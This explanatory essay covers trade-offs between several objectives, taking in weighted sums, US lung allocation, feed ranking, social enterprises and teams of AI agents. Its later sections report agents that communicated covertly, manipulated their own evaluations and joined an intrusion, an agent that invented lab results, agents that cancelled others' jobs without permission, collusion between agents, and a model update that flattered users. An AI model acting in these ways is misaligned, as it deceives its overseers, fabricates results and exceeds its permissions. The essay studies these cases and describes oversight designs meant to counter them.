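Leaving the choice to a person avoids these problems when few options remain. But adding goals usually leaves more options undominated. If a hospital has 100 plans with random, unrelated scores, on average about 5 are undominated with two goals, 28 with four and 82 with eight, so a manager with eight goals would still have to read most of the plans.

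Planners often combine these rules. In goal programming, a method from the 1950s, they set a target for each goal and minimise the shortfalls. They can minimise a weighted sum of the shortfalls, minimise them in order of priority, or minimise the largest one. The basic method gives no credit for exceeding a target, so if both targets are 4, it rates a plan scoring (4, 4) as highly as one scoring (6, 6).

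### Should the mixed plan win?

If the hospital makes this choice every year, it could do better than the balanced plan by alternating between the treatment plan and the teaching plan. It would then average 5 on both goals, compared with 4 on both for the balanced plan. Tossing a coin each year would give the same average in the long run. Weighted sums therefore aren't necessarily faulty because they never select the balanced plan.

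The mixed plan therefore makes most sense when averaging doesn't work, such as when the choice comes only once or a zero does lasting harm. A hospital that stops teaching for a year might lose its trainees and the senior doctors who taught them. Averages can also hide who is harmed. If the two scores measured the treatment of two groups of patients, alternating would leave one group untreated every year, and a patient who died in the first year would gain nothing from the second.

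Much also depends on what the scores mean. The weighted sum counts going from 0 to 4 on training as worth exactly as much as going from 6 to 10. If the first few points matter most, the hospital should rescale the scores, for example by taking square roots. The treatment plan then scores 3.2 and 0, the mixed plan scores 2 and 2, and with equal weights the mixed plan wins. A defender of weighted sums can fairly blame the original scores. But whoever chose the square root also decided how much balance is worth, and the weights alone don't show that decision.

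### A dial between adding goals and protecting the worst one

Economists have a formula that makes the decision about balance explicit. The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, combines two goals as follows:

U = (θ₁x₁^ρ + θ₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the scores, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights, which add up to 1, and U is the combined score. The exponent ρ controls how easily a gain on one goal makes up for a loss on the other. With equal weights, the three plans score:

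| Exponent ρ | What the formula resembles | Treatment or teaching plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted sum | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | | 3.97 | 4 |
| 0.5 | | 2.5 | 4 |
| Close to 0 | Multiplying the scores | 0 | 4 |
| Very negative | Worst-goal rule | 0 | 4 |

For example, with an exponent of 0.5, the treatment plan scores (0.5 × √10)² = 2.5. The mixed plan scores higher whenever the exponent is below about 0.76.

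The exponent also determines whether a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. At 0.5, a plan with no training would beat the mixed plan if it scored more than 16 on healing. At −1, a plan that scored 2 on training could not beat the mixed plan, however high its healing score. Negative exponents therefore work somewhat like floors, although the effective minimum depends on the alternatives. No exponent gives one objective strict priority or sets a fixed floor.

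Because a negative number has no real square root, a firm that might lose money has to convert its profits to a scale that stays above zero before using the formula. The choice of conversion can change which option ranks first.

### Can an AI model learn the formula?

In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski tested whether a language model could make decisions according to a CES function. They invented a firm whose decisions affect shareholders, employees, consumers and society, and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, act as its manager. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model chose among two to five options for a wage, a price or a level of spending on social benefits. The prompt stated how each option would affect each group. The researchers then worked out which CES weights and exponent best explained the model's choices.

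Without any information about the firm, the model gave 38% of the weight to employees, 34% to shareholders, 15% to society and 13% to consumers. The researchers tried to change these weights either by describing the firm's industry and aims in the model's instructions or by training separate copies of the model on 10,000 scenarios each. Each copy learned to prefer an answer defending the option with the highest CES score over an answer defending another option.

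| Group | Balanced firm: target | Instructions only | After training | Non-profit: target | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 25% | 34% | 23% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Employees | 25% | 42% | 29% | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Consumers | 25% | 11% | 31% | 40% | 16% | 35% |
| Society | 25% | 12% | 18% | 20% | 19% | 27% |

Training brought the weights closer to the target overall but did not match it exactly. The non-profit's manager still gave shareholders 14% of the weight, when the target was zero. A copy trained to weigh only profit gave employees 27% of the weight. Foster and Rawski describe this as "mixed support" for their prediction that training would reproduce the intended weights. The comparison between training and instructions is also uneven, because the instructions described the firm's aims in words while training used exact numbers.

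A model could pass a statistical test of whether its exponent matches the target and still choose the opposite plan. The balanced firm's target was 0.75, and the trained model's estimated exponent was 0.91, a difference small enough to be chance. But with two equally weighted goals, an exponent of 0.75 narrowly favours the mixed plan, while 0.91 favours the treatment plan, by 4.7 to 4.

These scenarios also gave exact welfare figures for every group, so a spreadsheet could use the formula to find the best option. A trained model would be more useful where the effects are uncertain or exist only in written reports, and Foster and Rawski acknowledge that their experiments don't cover such decisions. They also point out that an organisation may not have settled priorities to train a model on, because people work out their values while arguing about real cases.

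### Does choosing bring back the common scale?

A more basic objection is that keeping the goals separate only postpones the comparison. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) accepts that a set of undominated options represents plural values better than a single score. But an AI system must eventually act on one option, and Spizzirri sees three ways to choose it. The system can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale. It can pick arbitrarily, but then nobody can claim that the choice reflects human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions.

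The hospital example suggests this claim is partly too strong. A manager who picks the mixed plan isn't using hidden weights on the scores, because no weights would select that plan. Making one choice also doesn't commit the manager to a general exchange rate between healing and training. Setting a floor doesn't require a common scale either, only a judgement about how much training is too little.

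The objection is stronger over many decisions, however. If managers choose differently in similar cases, they can waste money through the value leakage that Herlitz described. More consistent choices reduce this waste, but they also look more as if they came from a formula. Somebody must also set the floors, and a floor of 3 instead of 2 may leave some patients without treatment.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, respond that many AI systems fail at an earlier step, when they have to work out which goals apply. Depending on the situation, they argue, a goal may be a preference that the system can trade off or a constraint that it must not. They accept a single score for a task if it passes three tests:

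- It ranks possible actions much as the responsible people would.
- Acting on it rarely breaks a constraint.
- Both of these still hold under unusual or hostile conditions.

They also prove that a weighted sum can fail whatever its weights. For instance, suppose the daughters of two patients each ask a hospital's AI system for their parent's diagnosis. Answering would be equally helpful and reveal equally sensitive information in both cases, so the scores are identical. But only one parent has agreed to share the diagnosis. The system should answer that parent's daughter and refuse the other, and no weighting of identical scores can produce different decisions.

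Adding consent to the inputs would fix this example, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The hard part is knowing which facts to include before something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the system choose to ask a question, admit uncertainty or pass the case to a person when the goals are unclear. This partly answers Spizzirri's third point, because people would need to judge only the difficult cases. But the paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how many cases that would be. The experiments with agents under pressure also give reason for caution, since many agents broke rules they had read and written down.

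A separate line of research, pluralistic alignment, treats disagreement between people as something an AI system should represent instead of averaging away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 studies and describe three versions, using the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

| Version | What the model does | How researchers would test it |
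|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of views that people hold | Check that it covers the views people support |
| Steerable | Answers from a stated viewpoint, such as giving priority to people who have trouble walking | Check that it follows that viewpoint faithfully |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in the population do | Compare its shares with a survey |

All three avoid forcing every view onto one scale, but they suit conversation better than action. A model can explain three views about car-free streets, but the city still has to open or close each street. A model that matches the public's overall answers may misrepresent groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size support a proposal. A model that reverses those figures still gets the overall 50% right. Only four of the studies that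 met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria tested the Overton version, and none of the four checked it separately for countries or social groups.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between one rule for everybody and a separate rule for each person. The method groups people with similar priorities and finds weights that everyone in a group can accept, given how far each is willing to move. In tests on data from two surveys, it produced agreements closer to people's own views than existing methods did. This could work for services that can differ between groups, but not for a single decision that the groups must share, such as who gets the only free bed.

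### One score for donated lungs

The United States uses a weighted sum for a decision that no group can make separately. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. The ranking used to place patients in categories and offer the lungs to one category after another, which is a kind of strict priority. A patient just outside a boundary came after everyone inside it. On March 9, 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, replaced the categories with one score. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, lists its parts and a later change to them:

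| Goal | What earns points | Share of points before the change | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent deaths while waiting | Low chance of surviving a year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Long survival afterwards | High expected survival over five years | 25% | 23.6% |
| Fairness to patients who are hard to match | Blood type, height and immune sensitivity | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for particular patients | Being under 18 (20%), or having donated an organ (5%) | 25% | 23.6% |
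| Efficient placement | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10% | 15% |

Scientific calculation alone could not have produced these weights, but researchers provided evidence about the weights implied by past policy and the likely effects of new ones. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, tested whether they could use the old rules' rankings to recover the importance those rules implicitly gave each factor. The network also asked patients and professionals to compare the goals in pairs. A team led by the lung specialist Maryam Valapour then simulated six possible versions of the score on patients who were waiting in 2018 and 2019, and compared them with the existing system.

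The simulations wrongly let people with blood type O receive lungs from any donor, when they can receive them only from type O donors, and so predicted that the new score would help them. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first three months, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276 while those for every other blood type rose. A goal can have much less influence than its published weight suggests. Blood type could count for up to 5 of the 100 points, but the scale gave type O patients only 0.455.

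On September 27, 2023, the network raised type O patients to the full 5 points. Their transplant rate rose by 29%, after allowing for differences between patients. Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the correction had applied from the start:

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| O | 58 more | 4.6 fewer |
| A | 49 fewer | 4.1 more |
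| B | About 10 fewer | 0.7 more |
| AB | Almost none | None |

The total number of deaths was about 105 either way, so anyone watching only that total would have missed the problem. This is a practical argument for the "slate of metrics" that Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky propose in *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022). They recommend looking at several measures together because one measure can show a problem that doesn't appear in the others. The network used some of its measures to check how the score was working instead of including them in it, so it didn't need to give those measures weights.

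#### Did fewer people die waiting?

OPTN (2024) compared the year before the new score with the year after. The combined rate of deaths and removals of patients too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 years of patient waiting time. The transplant rate rose by 16%. Over a longer period, HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* also reports lower mortality on the waiting list and no change in survival six months after a transplant.

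Later figures are less clear. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, counts only deaths among adults. The rate was 18.2 per 100 patient-years in 2013, fell to 13.4 after the change in 2023, and rose to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the low figure may have been temporary because the new system quickly gave transplants to the sickest patients, so those left on the list were healthier for a while.

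None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the score. The supply of donated lungs was also growing, and surgeons performed 326 more adult transplants in 2024 than in 2023. Among the sickest patients, the death rate fell from 214.3 per 100 patient-years in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024, but the old system was in force for most of that time. The score probably prevented some deaths, since it sent lungs further to reach urgent patients, but how many is uncertain.

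The gains set back another goal, limiting how far lungs travel. The share of transplants using lungs that travelled 500 miles or more rose from under 15% before the change to more than half by 2024. Equal access by race isn't one of the score's goals, and Black patients received 250 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 366 for White patients. The 2026 review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that short patients, women and some patients with high immune sensitivity appear to have gained access, while type O patients remain at a disadvantage.

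#### Changing the weights

Organisations that place organs can sometimes skip the ranked list, for example when they fear losing the organ. In October 2025 HRSA reported that this had become more common since the new score began. The network's board responded by raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cutting every other weight in proportion. The new weights took effect in 2026 under emergency powers.

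A change of five points can decide who gets a lung. Suppose one patient lives near the donor, with 20 points for medical and other factors and the full 10 for efficiency. Another lives far away, with 29 points for the other factors and 2 for efficiency. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores a change to the distance scale:

| Patient | Total under the old weights | Total under the new weights |
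|---|---|---|
| Lives nearby | 30 | 33.9 |
| Lives far away, with a stronger case on the other factors | 31 | 30.4 |

The network's own committee of lung experts opposed the change. According to a summary quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the committee "voted unanimously not to change" the points. In comments to HRSA, the University of Minnesota's transplant programme warned that more hard-to-match patients might die waiting. HRSA expects shorter journeys and fewer departures from the list, though it says the change won't end those departures.

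The published weights let critics see exactly what the board had given up and for what, but they didn't increase agreement on the decision. They also had no effect on organs placed outside the list.

### What should a social media feed rank?

Social media feeds also use weighted sums, but usually of things that people do on the platform. Code that Twitter published in 2023 predicted how likely a user was to like, reply to or share a post, among other actions, then took a weighted sum of these predictions. The weight for a reply was 27 times the weight for a like. The formula had many parts, but most measured engagement, so it was still an incomplete proxy for what users value.

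In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts that Twitter had selected for each user with recent posts from accounts the user followed, shown in time order. In February 2023, about 800 users told the researchers what each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see such posts.

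| Share of political posts | Chosen by Twitter's ranking | In time order |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, but not its political posts. The researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility but also tended to remove posts from the other political side. Stated preferences measured what people wanted better than clicks did, but ranking by them alone could have narrowed the feed in another way. Because the researchers only recalculated the order of posts that people had already judged, they couldn't tell how people would behave after months of using such a feed.

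The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray at the University of California, Berkeley, tested alternative ways of ranking social media feeds with real users. Research teams proposed methods, and the organisers chose five. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension reordered their feeds using one of the five methods or, for a control group, left the feeds unchanged.

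On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. These effects are small, though the extension didn't change what people saw on their phones. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported more negative experiences on social media.

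The effect on engagement was small and varied by platform. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Platforms may therefore be able to pursue a second objective without losing much engagement. The rise in negative experiences is a reason to keep measuring more than hostility and time spent, since a ranking could improve both and still make the feed less pleasant to use.

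## How can work and authority be divided so that several objectives survive?

The formula for allocating donated lungs gave patients with blood type O too few points for more than six months before the transplant network corrected it. A decision rule can include an objective and still neglect it, so somebody has to notice and have the power to act. Organisations often try to arrange this by making different people responsible for different objectives. Dividing goals among departments worked well in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested separating jobs that are easy to measure from jobs that aren't. But departments with different goals have to settle their disagreements.

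Social enterprises constantly face this problem because they sell goods or services to support a social mission. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) draws on interviews at hundreds of social enterprises, charities and companies, in which the vast majority of interviewees said their social and financial goals did not always align.

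### Separate staff who have to negotiate

Work-integration enterprises, such as France's ENVIE recycling network, hire people who have been unemployed for a long time, train them, and sell what they produce. Workers bring in revenue and learn job skills on the production line, while social workers help them sort out their housing or health and write a CV. Workers need both, but meeting with a social worker takes time away from production.

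Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015), in *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, studied French enterprises of this kind using data from 2003 to 2007. Those whose founders had strongly emphasised the social mission tended to be less productive. Lower productivity affects the mission too, because an enterprise that earns less can do less for its workers.

Battilana and colleagues compared individual cases to see how some enterprises avoided this problem. One effective approach was to make social workers responsible for support and production supervisors responsible for output, and to create "spaces of negotiation" where the two groups discussed trade-offs until they agreed. For example, they might decide how many hours a new worker should spend with a social worker during a busy month.

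These meetings take time and can fail. At some enterprises, social workers and supervisors opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralysing the organisation. The evidence for the meetings is weaker than the evidence on founders because it comes from comparing cases, not from the statistical analysis.

Some organisations instead give everyone both goals. The Bolivian lender Los Andes, which made small loans to poor entrepreneurs, hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to care about both the clients and the loan book. It avoided experienced bankers and social workers because they might have brought conflicting loyalties. Combining the goals is easier for such a lender because the customers who pay interest are also the people it wants to help.

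An AI version of the French arrangement would make one agent responsible for cost and another for care, and let neither act until both agreed. Just letting the agents exchange messages would be weaker, because they would not have to reach an agreement.

### Guardrails at Digital Divide Data

Digital Divide Data began in Cambodia in 2001. It hired disadvantaged people to do data entry for paying clients, gave them scholarships and training, and helped them move into better jobs. Smith and Besharov (2017), in *Bowing Before Dual Gods*, followed its first ten years through visits, board meetings, 34 interviews and more than 3,000 documents.

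They use the word "guardrails" for the people, structures and outside relationships that stopped the organisation from veering too far towards either mission. The board included both business executives and people with experience of non-profits. From 2005 the organisation set separate social and business goals and kept separate accounts for each. It also appointed a full-time director for the social mission. When one mission was suffering, its defenders objected:

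| When | What was going wrong | Who objected | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Many new staff lacked basic skills, and money was running out | Managers, and a board member who warned of bankruptcy within three months | Made a sustainable business the priority and slowed expansion |
| About 2006 | Managers put efficiency ahead of staff development | Two other managers, and operators who formed a union | Changed staff policies and explained the two missions more clearly |
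| 2008 | The business was doing well, but the social model was hardly spreading | Board members and outside funders | Looked for ways to reach more people, including in Kenya |

By 2010 the organisation employed 500 operators, covered its operating costs and had helped more than 400 people into better-paid jobs. It was still growing five years later.

Its leaders kept both missions partly by redefining them. At first they gave priority to the most disadvantaged applicants and hoped to open offices in rural villages. Later they looked for disadvantaged people who could do the work, and they never opened a village office. Smith and Besharov credit this flexibility with preserving both missions. A critic could say that the social mission had drifted, since the applicants with the fewest skills lost out. A researcher judging between these views would want a measure that stayed the same throughout,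 such as how poor each year's recruits were.

The study covers one organisation, Digital Divide Data, which the researchers knew had succeeded. One of them was a friend of its founder. The study can't show whether similar organisations failed despite having guardrails. Besides guardrails, Digital Divide Data needed leaders who valued both missions. In 2005 it asked a general manager to resign for repeatedly putting efficiency ahead of staff development.

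An AI system that allocates hospital beds might similarly have one monitor for waiting times and another for training. Each would need its own data and the power to pause a change until managers had reviewed it. This arrangement would cause delays and some false alarms.

### How often do missions drift?

Mission drift is the tendency of an organisation with a social purpose to abandon that purpose, usually for financial reasons. Battilana mentions microfinance lenders that seemed to forget their mission of helping the very poor and charged extremely high interest rates.

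Financial pressure doesn't always narrow an institution to one objective. When more borrowers than expected defaulted at Avante, a Brazilian lender, its managers kept interest rates the same and accepted lower profits instead of passing the cost on to other clients. They expected new mobile technology to restore profits within months, and it did. A lender with smaller reserves might not have been able to wait.

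In 2010, Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm looked for mission drift across the microfinance industry, using 11 years of data from many countries. Their main measure was average loan size, since larger loans often go to richer people. The average loan had not grown across the industry as a whole, but higher profits and higher costs both tended to go with larger loans. Loan size is only a proxy for borrowers' poverty, so it could have missed other kinds of drift, such as lenders treating poor borrowers more harshly.

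### Firms that keep rival standards

The sociologist David Stark argues that disagreement about what counts as good work can help a firm. Beckert (2011), reviewing Stark's book *The Sense of Dissonance*, describes its three cases: a machine-tool factory in socialist Hungary, an internet company in New York and a Wall Street trading room. At the internet company, programmers, designers and business strategists disagreed about what was valuable in the same project.

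Stark calls this kind of organisation a heterarchy. Its units answer to one another under several standards, and no manager imposes a single standard from above. In a 2010 interview with The Society Pages, Stark said that organisations in fast-changing conditions can become trapped by their own successes, and that having several standards helps them avoid this. For instance, a firm that judges its websites only by sales may keep repeating a successful design after customers start to find it irritating.

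Stark argues that friction between standards is useful because it leads to discoveries, but this doesn't show that every objective survives. A firm may tolerate its designers' standards only because good design makes money, and drop them when it doesn't. Arguing over rival standards also takes time, and having several standards makes failure easier to excuse, as Jensen warned. Close study of three firms can show how such disagreements work, but not how often they make firms more successful.

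For AI, a similar arrangement would have separate evaluators judge the same proposal by different standards and show managers each score.

### What the law protects

All these arrangements depend on leaders who want to keep them. New owners or directors may not, so some companies write their mission into their legal structure or seek outside certification.

B Corp certification is easily confused with the benefit corporation, a type of company defined by law. The certification comes from B Lab, a non-profit that had certified 2,600 companies by 2018, according to Battilana. Companies had to reach a minimum score for their effects on workers, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment, and renew the certificate every two years. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, has offered a form of benefit corporation, called a public benefit corporation, since 2013.

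The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This lets them give up some profit for the public benefit, but the law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so workers and customers can't. Shareholders can also normally vote to give up public benefit status. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection to corporate promises still largely applies, because directors keep wide discretion and answer mainly to shareholders.

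Anthropic and OpenAI both use this legal form, but they add a separate body with power over the board:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, since its October 2025 restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Its main power | Electing some of the directors, a share designed to grow into a majority | Appointing and removing the company's directors |
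| A weakness | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent | The Foundation owns a large stake, so it gains when the company becomes more valuable |

Delaware's attorney general also obtained a stronger commitment from OpenAI, which requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This gives the mission strict priority, but only on those questions. Somebody still has to decide which questions count as safety, and the mission can support opposing choices, as when releasing a model early would help many people but leave less time for testing.

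Controlling the board also has limited effect on everyday choices. A non-profit already controlled OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The non-profit's directors did not set the weight given to user ratings.

These legal forms also have practical drawbacks. Battilana found that lawyers often advised social enterprises against new legal forms, partly because the lawyers were unfamiliar with them.

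For AI agents, the equivalent of a law is a rule enforced from outside the agent. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents that behave well alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. They propose a map of what each agent may do, what others can observe, and what penalties follow. In a test of this idea in simulated markets, cited in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against collusion made no reliable difference.

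### Seven principles for groups of AI agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and tried to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Large groups of agents can evidently organise themselves in ways nobody designed to pursue objectives they weren't given.

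Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven principles for designing such organisations deliberately. They draw on research into how people share resources, produce knowledge and divide work. The main example is a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents:

| Principle | Example at the journal | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions to shared goods | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | Hasty reviews that only earn credit |
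| Accountable and contestable authority | Agents become editors on the strength of their record, and authors can appeal | Established editors gather more power |
| Separation of functions | One decision covers whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves | Harder coordination |
| Independent and varied judgement | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's | Useful information spreads more slowly |
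| Criticism and correction | Papers stay open to challenge, and finding errors earns rewards | Pointless disputes |
| Human direction with freedom for agents | People choose the research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever progress is easiest to measure |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | Agents find ways around the new rules |

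The most direct way to protect several objectives is to separate functions, so that each objective gets its own decision. If a journal judges soundness and importance in one decision, it may never publish a careful study that confirms an old result, because the result isn't exciting. With separate decisions, it can accept the study and still rank it below a more important discovery.

Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses and runs an experimental journal called MoltJournal that uses five of them. AI makes such experiments easier because researchers can put identical groups of agents under different rules, whereas no two hospitals are identical.

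### A purpose instead of a goal

Asaria and colleagues built Research City, a large organisation of AI agents. Their first principle is to give agents "a purpose, not a goal". A goal is an outcome to reach, such as proving a tighter limit on some number, while a purpose is a practice to carry out well, such as being a researcher who advances the field. An agent with a purpose can succeed by reporting a negative result or giving good reasons to stop.

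In one test, a group of agents was asked to find tighter limits on a quantity in mathematics, with proofs that a person could check by hand. The group found none and said so, reporting the best limits it could verify and where each method got stuck. By contrast, the clinical-trial agent invented lab results to reach its target. But the mathematics result comes from a single test, and no comparison group was given the same task phrased as a goal, so the purpose may have had little to do with the result.

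Research City tries to support the purpose through the way it distributes resources:

1. A person called the mayor announces a research topic and a budget of computing time.
2. Lead agents, each with its own memory and research style, decide whether to propose a project. They can decline and explain why.
3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one on its method, one on its value for money and one on its boldness.
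4. The best proposals receive funding, and each lead agent directs a group of other agents to do the work.
5. Agents whose role is to be sceptical can apply for funding to check the results.

About ten thousand agents have taken part in the system as researchers. Labs submitted around 150 proposals, and a few dozen became projects. The mayor asked only for better ways to do the first stage of training language models. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing by expanding a small trained model instead of starting from scratch. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and the mayor has opened another round of funding to settle it.

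The three judges resemble Stark's rival standards, though a ranking still combines their scores into one order. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two did, on a 100-point scale. A constant gap wouldn't affect a ranking based on averages. But if the boldness judge's scores also varied more than the others', boldness would count for more than intended.

A purpose may also turn back into a goal if rewards depend on results. A lab keeps its funding after a negative result, but reputation depends on successful projects, and Asaria and colleagues have not settled whether a well-run project with a negative result counts as a success. They have also not yet compared Research City with unorganised agents, or with one agent that assigns all the work, when each system has the same amount of computing.

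### A team with a safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient would pay for treating only 14 patients. So every agent or team had to trade one goal off against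 the other.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on another.

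Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not close it either. The most reliable change was to give the team both a document setting out the safety requirements and a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change anyone's code.

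The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. An AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage remained after allowing for those three behaviours:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | Advantage left after allowing for the three behaviours |
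|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for most of the difference between teams and single agents, and for most of the lead's effect. The gain from group chat was small enough to be due to chance. The document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious within their own part of the job. This analysis is persuasive for sepsis, but the behaviours explained much less on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic.

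A safety lead doesn't protect every objective equally. In the sepsis task, catching more cases almost always meant spending more, so the lead moved the team back towards the balance a single agent would choose. Srinivasan and colleagues treat that balance as the right one. A hospital that wanted to spend less would have to decide whether it agreed, and a team that tended to neglect cost might need a cost lead instead.

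### When every agent works for someone else

The agents in those teams at least had the same task. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, each agent served a different person, and all of them drew on a shared resource. The researchers compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

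| Setting | Coordinator | Team whose agents could send messages | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers sharing a queue to add code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling the agents which work mattered most |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 84% booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
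| Friends sharing a food order or trip | Met one person's special request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages |

When more agents shared the computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Opus 5 agents never did this.

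Messages did little good when agents acted before reading them. In the group orders, the person's request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had often gone ahead without having read it. Putting a lead in charge of the final order did not help. When the researchers repeated failed orders with Opus 5, teams with a lead met the request in 47% of them, about the same as a plain repeat. Making the agent read its messages first raised this to 73%.

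At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other directly, though they could still read shared notes. Three instructions raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, use what agents heard from other callers such as relatives, and book before ending the call.

The measure of success also affects how good a coordinator looks. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues measured success by the total value of everyone's finished jobs. A coordinator that maximised this total could leave one researcher with nothing, and that researcher might reasonably prefer a separate agent. Strangers may also lack a lead or coordinator they all accept.

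### Can copies of one model act like departments?

The safety lead ran on the same model as its eight colleagues, so a team doesn't always need agents with different values to protect a neglected objective. It can be enough to give one copy clear responsibility for that objective and the authority to act on it. Copies also have no careers to protect, and managers can reassign them immediately.

French social workers could draw on their own training, experience and professional loyalties in negotiations, so they could resist a supervisor who wanted more hours on the production line. But an AI agent's role may consist only of a few lines of instructions, and many agents have broken written rules under pressure. The graduates whom Los Andes trained from scratch may be more like AI agents than the social workers are, though even they could remember past disputes and refuse an order.

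Copies of an AI agent also tend to make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity (2026)*, groups of identical agents had to spread their work between options. When the agents of one model all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the same option in all 24 trials. The way identical agents respond to identical information could explain the average loss of completed work, even if each agent chose independently.

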